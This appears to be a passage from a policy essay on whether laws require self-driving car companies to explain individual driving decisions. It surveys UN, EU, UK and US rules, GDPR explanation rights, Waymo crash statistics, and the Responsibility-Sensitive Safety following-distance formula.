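The law could impose four different duties here. A duty to record would require the car to save what it detected and did. A duty to report would require the company to tell an authority about the crash. A duty to justify safety would require the company to have shown beforehand that its cars were safe enough to be on the road. Only a duty to explain the decision would require the company to say why this car did not stop for Molly, so a company could fully meet the other three without giving her parents an answer.

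A UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one of the two, the UN Regulation, is binding on countries that apply it, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. The other, the Global Technical Regulation, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Both cover level 3 and above, so they don't apply to a system like Autopilot, which needs a supervising driver.

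The binding version was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the text, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July. It counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, so it could be adopted in early 2027 at the earliest.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, mainly through a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. In the forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* lists separate requirements for cars to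 store safety-relevant data and for manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences.

None of these outlines mentions a duty to explain an individual driving decision. An explanation could still be part of a safety case. Suppose a company claims that its car gives way at crossings, argues that the planner responds to pedestrians, and offers 10,000 successful stops as evidence. Those stops would not rule out the brake-light shortcut, so an assessor could reasonably ask for counterfactual tests as well. A heat map that only looks right would make the safety case worse by giving the assessor unjustified confidence.

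The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Because the systems are so complex, manufacturers must document that theirs poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users, in addition to passing tests. They must also report data from vehicles in use. A 2026 amendment adds separate technical specifications for automated valet parking.

The EU's AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to vehicle law. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, including those on transparency and record-keeping, do not apply directly to AI that falls under the EU's vehicle-approval rules, but the Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Act also contains a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but this covers only listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and driving a car is not one of them.

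The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, comes closer to imposing a duty to explain. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions that use their personal data and significantly affect them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to a woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the credit firm claims a trade secret, a court or data-protection authority examines the information and decides how much she may see.

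"Actually applied" is close to what researchers mean by "faithful", so the ruling sets a demanding standard. It probably wouldn't help Molly's parents much. They would have to argue that the car processed her personal data and used it to make a decision about her in the sense the law intends, which would be difficult because the planner failed to detect her. Omeiza and colleagues argue that autonomous vehicles should not be exempt from the GDPR's provisions on explanation, but their main example is a car that reveals where a passenger goes and when. That is a good reason to control the use of trip records. The provisions would help a driver whose insurer automatically raised the premium because of those records, but they would not establish why a car braked.

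The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how it drives. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, not to assign blame. It makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or to withhold information it should have provided, and both offences would have been relevant to Cruise. The penalties are heavier when a death or serious injury follows. Much of the scheme depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to have all of it running in the second half of 2027.

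Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that the United States had no federal safety rule in force specifically for automated driving. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked for views on the UN template, which includes safety management, testing, a safety case and monitoring. The US can adopt all or part of the template, or explain in writing why it can't.

Federal crash reporting is more developed. An NHTSA order from 2021 covers both automated systems and level 2 driver assistance. A system counts as involved if it was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a crash stays in the data even if the system switched off in the last second. In 2026 NHTSA asked for a three-year renewal of its authority to collect the reports, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

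The order has allowed companies to claim confidentiality for the description of what happened and the software version, the two entries an outsider would most want. Outsiders need the description to tell whether several crashes share a cause, and the version to tell whether an update fixed it.

| Rules | Record | Report | Justify safety | Explain one driving decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation, not yet in force | Yes | Yes | Yes | No general duty |
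| EU vehicle approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | No general duty |
| UK Act, partly in force | Through authorisation | Through authorisation | Yes | No general duty |
| US federal rules | Limited | Yes | No general duty | No general duty |

The International Transport Forum would go further than any of them. It recommends that developers design driving AI to explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions. It says this ensures that identified risks do not return, but an explanation can't ensure that, because someone still has to make the repair and test it. The Forum's more practical advice is that companies report incidents together with the distance driven and the conditions, and that authorities hire and train people who can interpret the results. It acknowledges that most people with these skills work in the private sector, which may limit regulators more than any gap in the rules.

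Omeiza and colleagues surveyed technical standards in 2021 and found none on explainability for autonomous driving. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published soon afterwards, covers the transparency of autonomous systems in general. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 separately for several audiences, including users, certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses, so a company could promise investigators a detailed log and passengers a simple answer. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document specific to road vehicles, guides companies in arguing that a car's AI is safe, including how they choose data and monitor the system after release. A company that follows it should be better prepared to explain a failure, but the document is about safety and treats explanation as one possible means of achieving it.

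### Can crash statistics replace explanations?

Regulators could reasonably decide that they don't need explanations. Doctors used anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients stayed asleep and woke up again. Licensing authorities also approve human drivers without asking how their brains work. If a company's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, requiring the company to explain each decision first could keep safer cars off the road.

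The best evidence for this view comes from Waymo. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result and chose the comparison, but the difference is large enough that modest errors in the human benchmark would not reverse it. No explanation method described in the research has evidence of safety benefits close to this scale.

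Such figures are weaker for rarer events. If fatal crashes occur at a rate *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *m* miles is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-rm}$$

To be 95% confident that a car's rate is below *r*, a company needs this probability to be 5%, which gives *m* = ln(20)/*r*. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven about that far in total, so it may soon have enough data to draw conclusions about deaths too. But an authority has to decide whether to let a new company start before the company has such a record.

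The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. A company that retrains its model every few months never drives 275 million miles with one version. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), a summary of a UN document, includes the recommendation that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. Someone then has to judge whether a change is significant, and knowing which cues the old and new models respond to would be much more useful for that than last year's crash rate.

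A serious fault can also disappear in an average. Suppose construction zones make up 0.5% of a fleet's miles, and an update makes crashes there ten times as likely. If the fleet previously had 82% fewer crashes than human drivers, its new rate relative to theirs is

$$0.18 \times (0.995 + 0.005 \times 10) = 0.188$$

In this invented case, the headline figure falls from 82% to 81%, a change nobody would notice. But California did bar Waymo from its freeways after cars had driven into work zones, in the same month that Fortune reported the 82% figure. Both the good average and the restriction can be justified.

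The International Transport Forum wants authorities to supplement simple comparisons between automated and human driving with like-for-like ones, and to check whether risk moves from one group to another. For example, a fleet might prevent 90 of every 100 injury crashes that human drivers would have had but cause 8 new ones, leaving 18 crashes, an 82% reduction. The people hurt in those 8 would have been unharmed with a human driver. They are entitled to ask what went wrong, but the average reduction can't be used to identify them or explain their crashes.

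Outcomes are therefore a better basis than explanations for deciding whether a large, established fleet should stay on the road. Explanations are more useful for deciding what to repair, whether a repair worked, and sometimes who should pay. It would be a mistake to keep a safe fleet off the road until its neural networks are fully explained, or to excuse a company from investigating a particular crash because its fleet is safe on average.

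### Checking plans against traffic law

Another alternative is to check whether each planned trajectory obeys the law. The International Transport Forum recommends machine-readable traffic rules, and a check against them would give a clear reason for rejecting a plan even if the planner were a black box. However, traffic laws often use terms such as "sufficient distance", which someone must define numerically before a program can check them.

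Omeiza and colleagues mention a proposal by Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz to settle fault with mathematical models. Their best-known rule, part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The rear car travels at speed *v_r* and the front car at *v_f*. The rule assumes the worst case, that the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *b_f*. Meanwhile, the rear car keeps accelerating at *a* for its response time *ρ*, then brakes at *b_r*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

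Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of half a second, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 22.8 metres if the rear car has to brake at only 4 m/s², and 13.6 metres if it has to brake at 6 m/s². In identical traffic, a car following at 18 metres breaks the rule in the first case and obeys it in the second.

The choice of that number can decide who is to blame for a crash, and the people proposing the formula have a stake in it. Shashua runs Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Under such a model, a car that always follows the rules is by definition not at fault, which would appeal to a manufacturer facing lawsuits. The formula is public and anyone can check the arithmetic, which is an advantage over explanations of a neural network's decisions. But a public authority should choose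 the braking figures, because assuming firmer braking lets cars follow more closely, leaving the people in them and in the car ahead with less room if the brakes or the road are worse than assumed.
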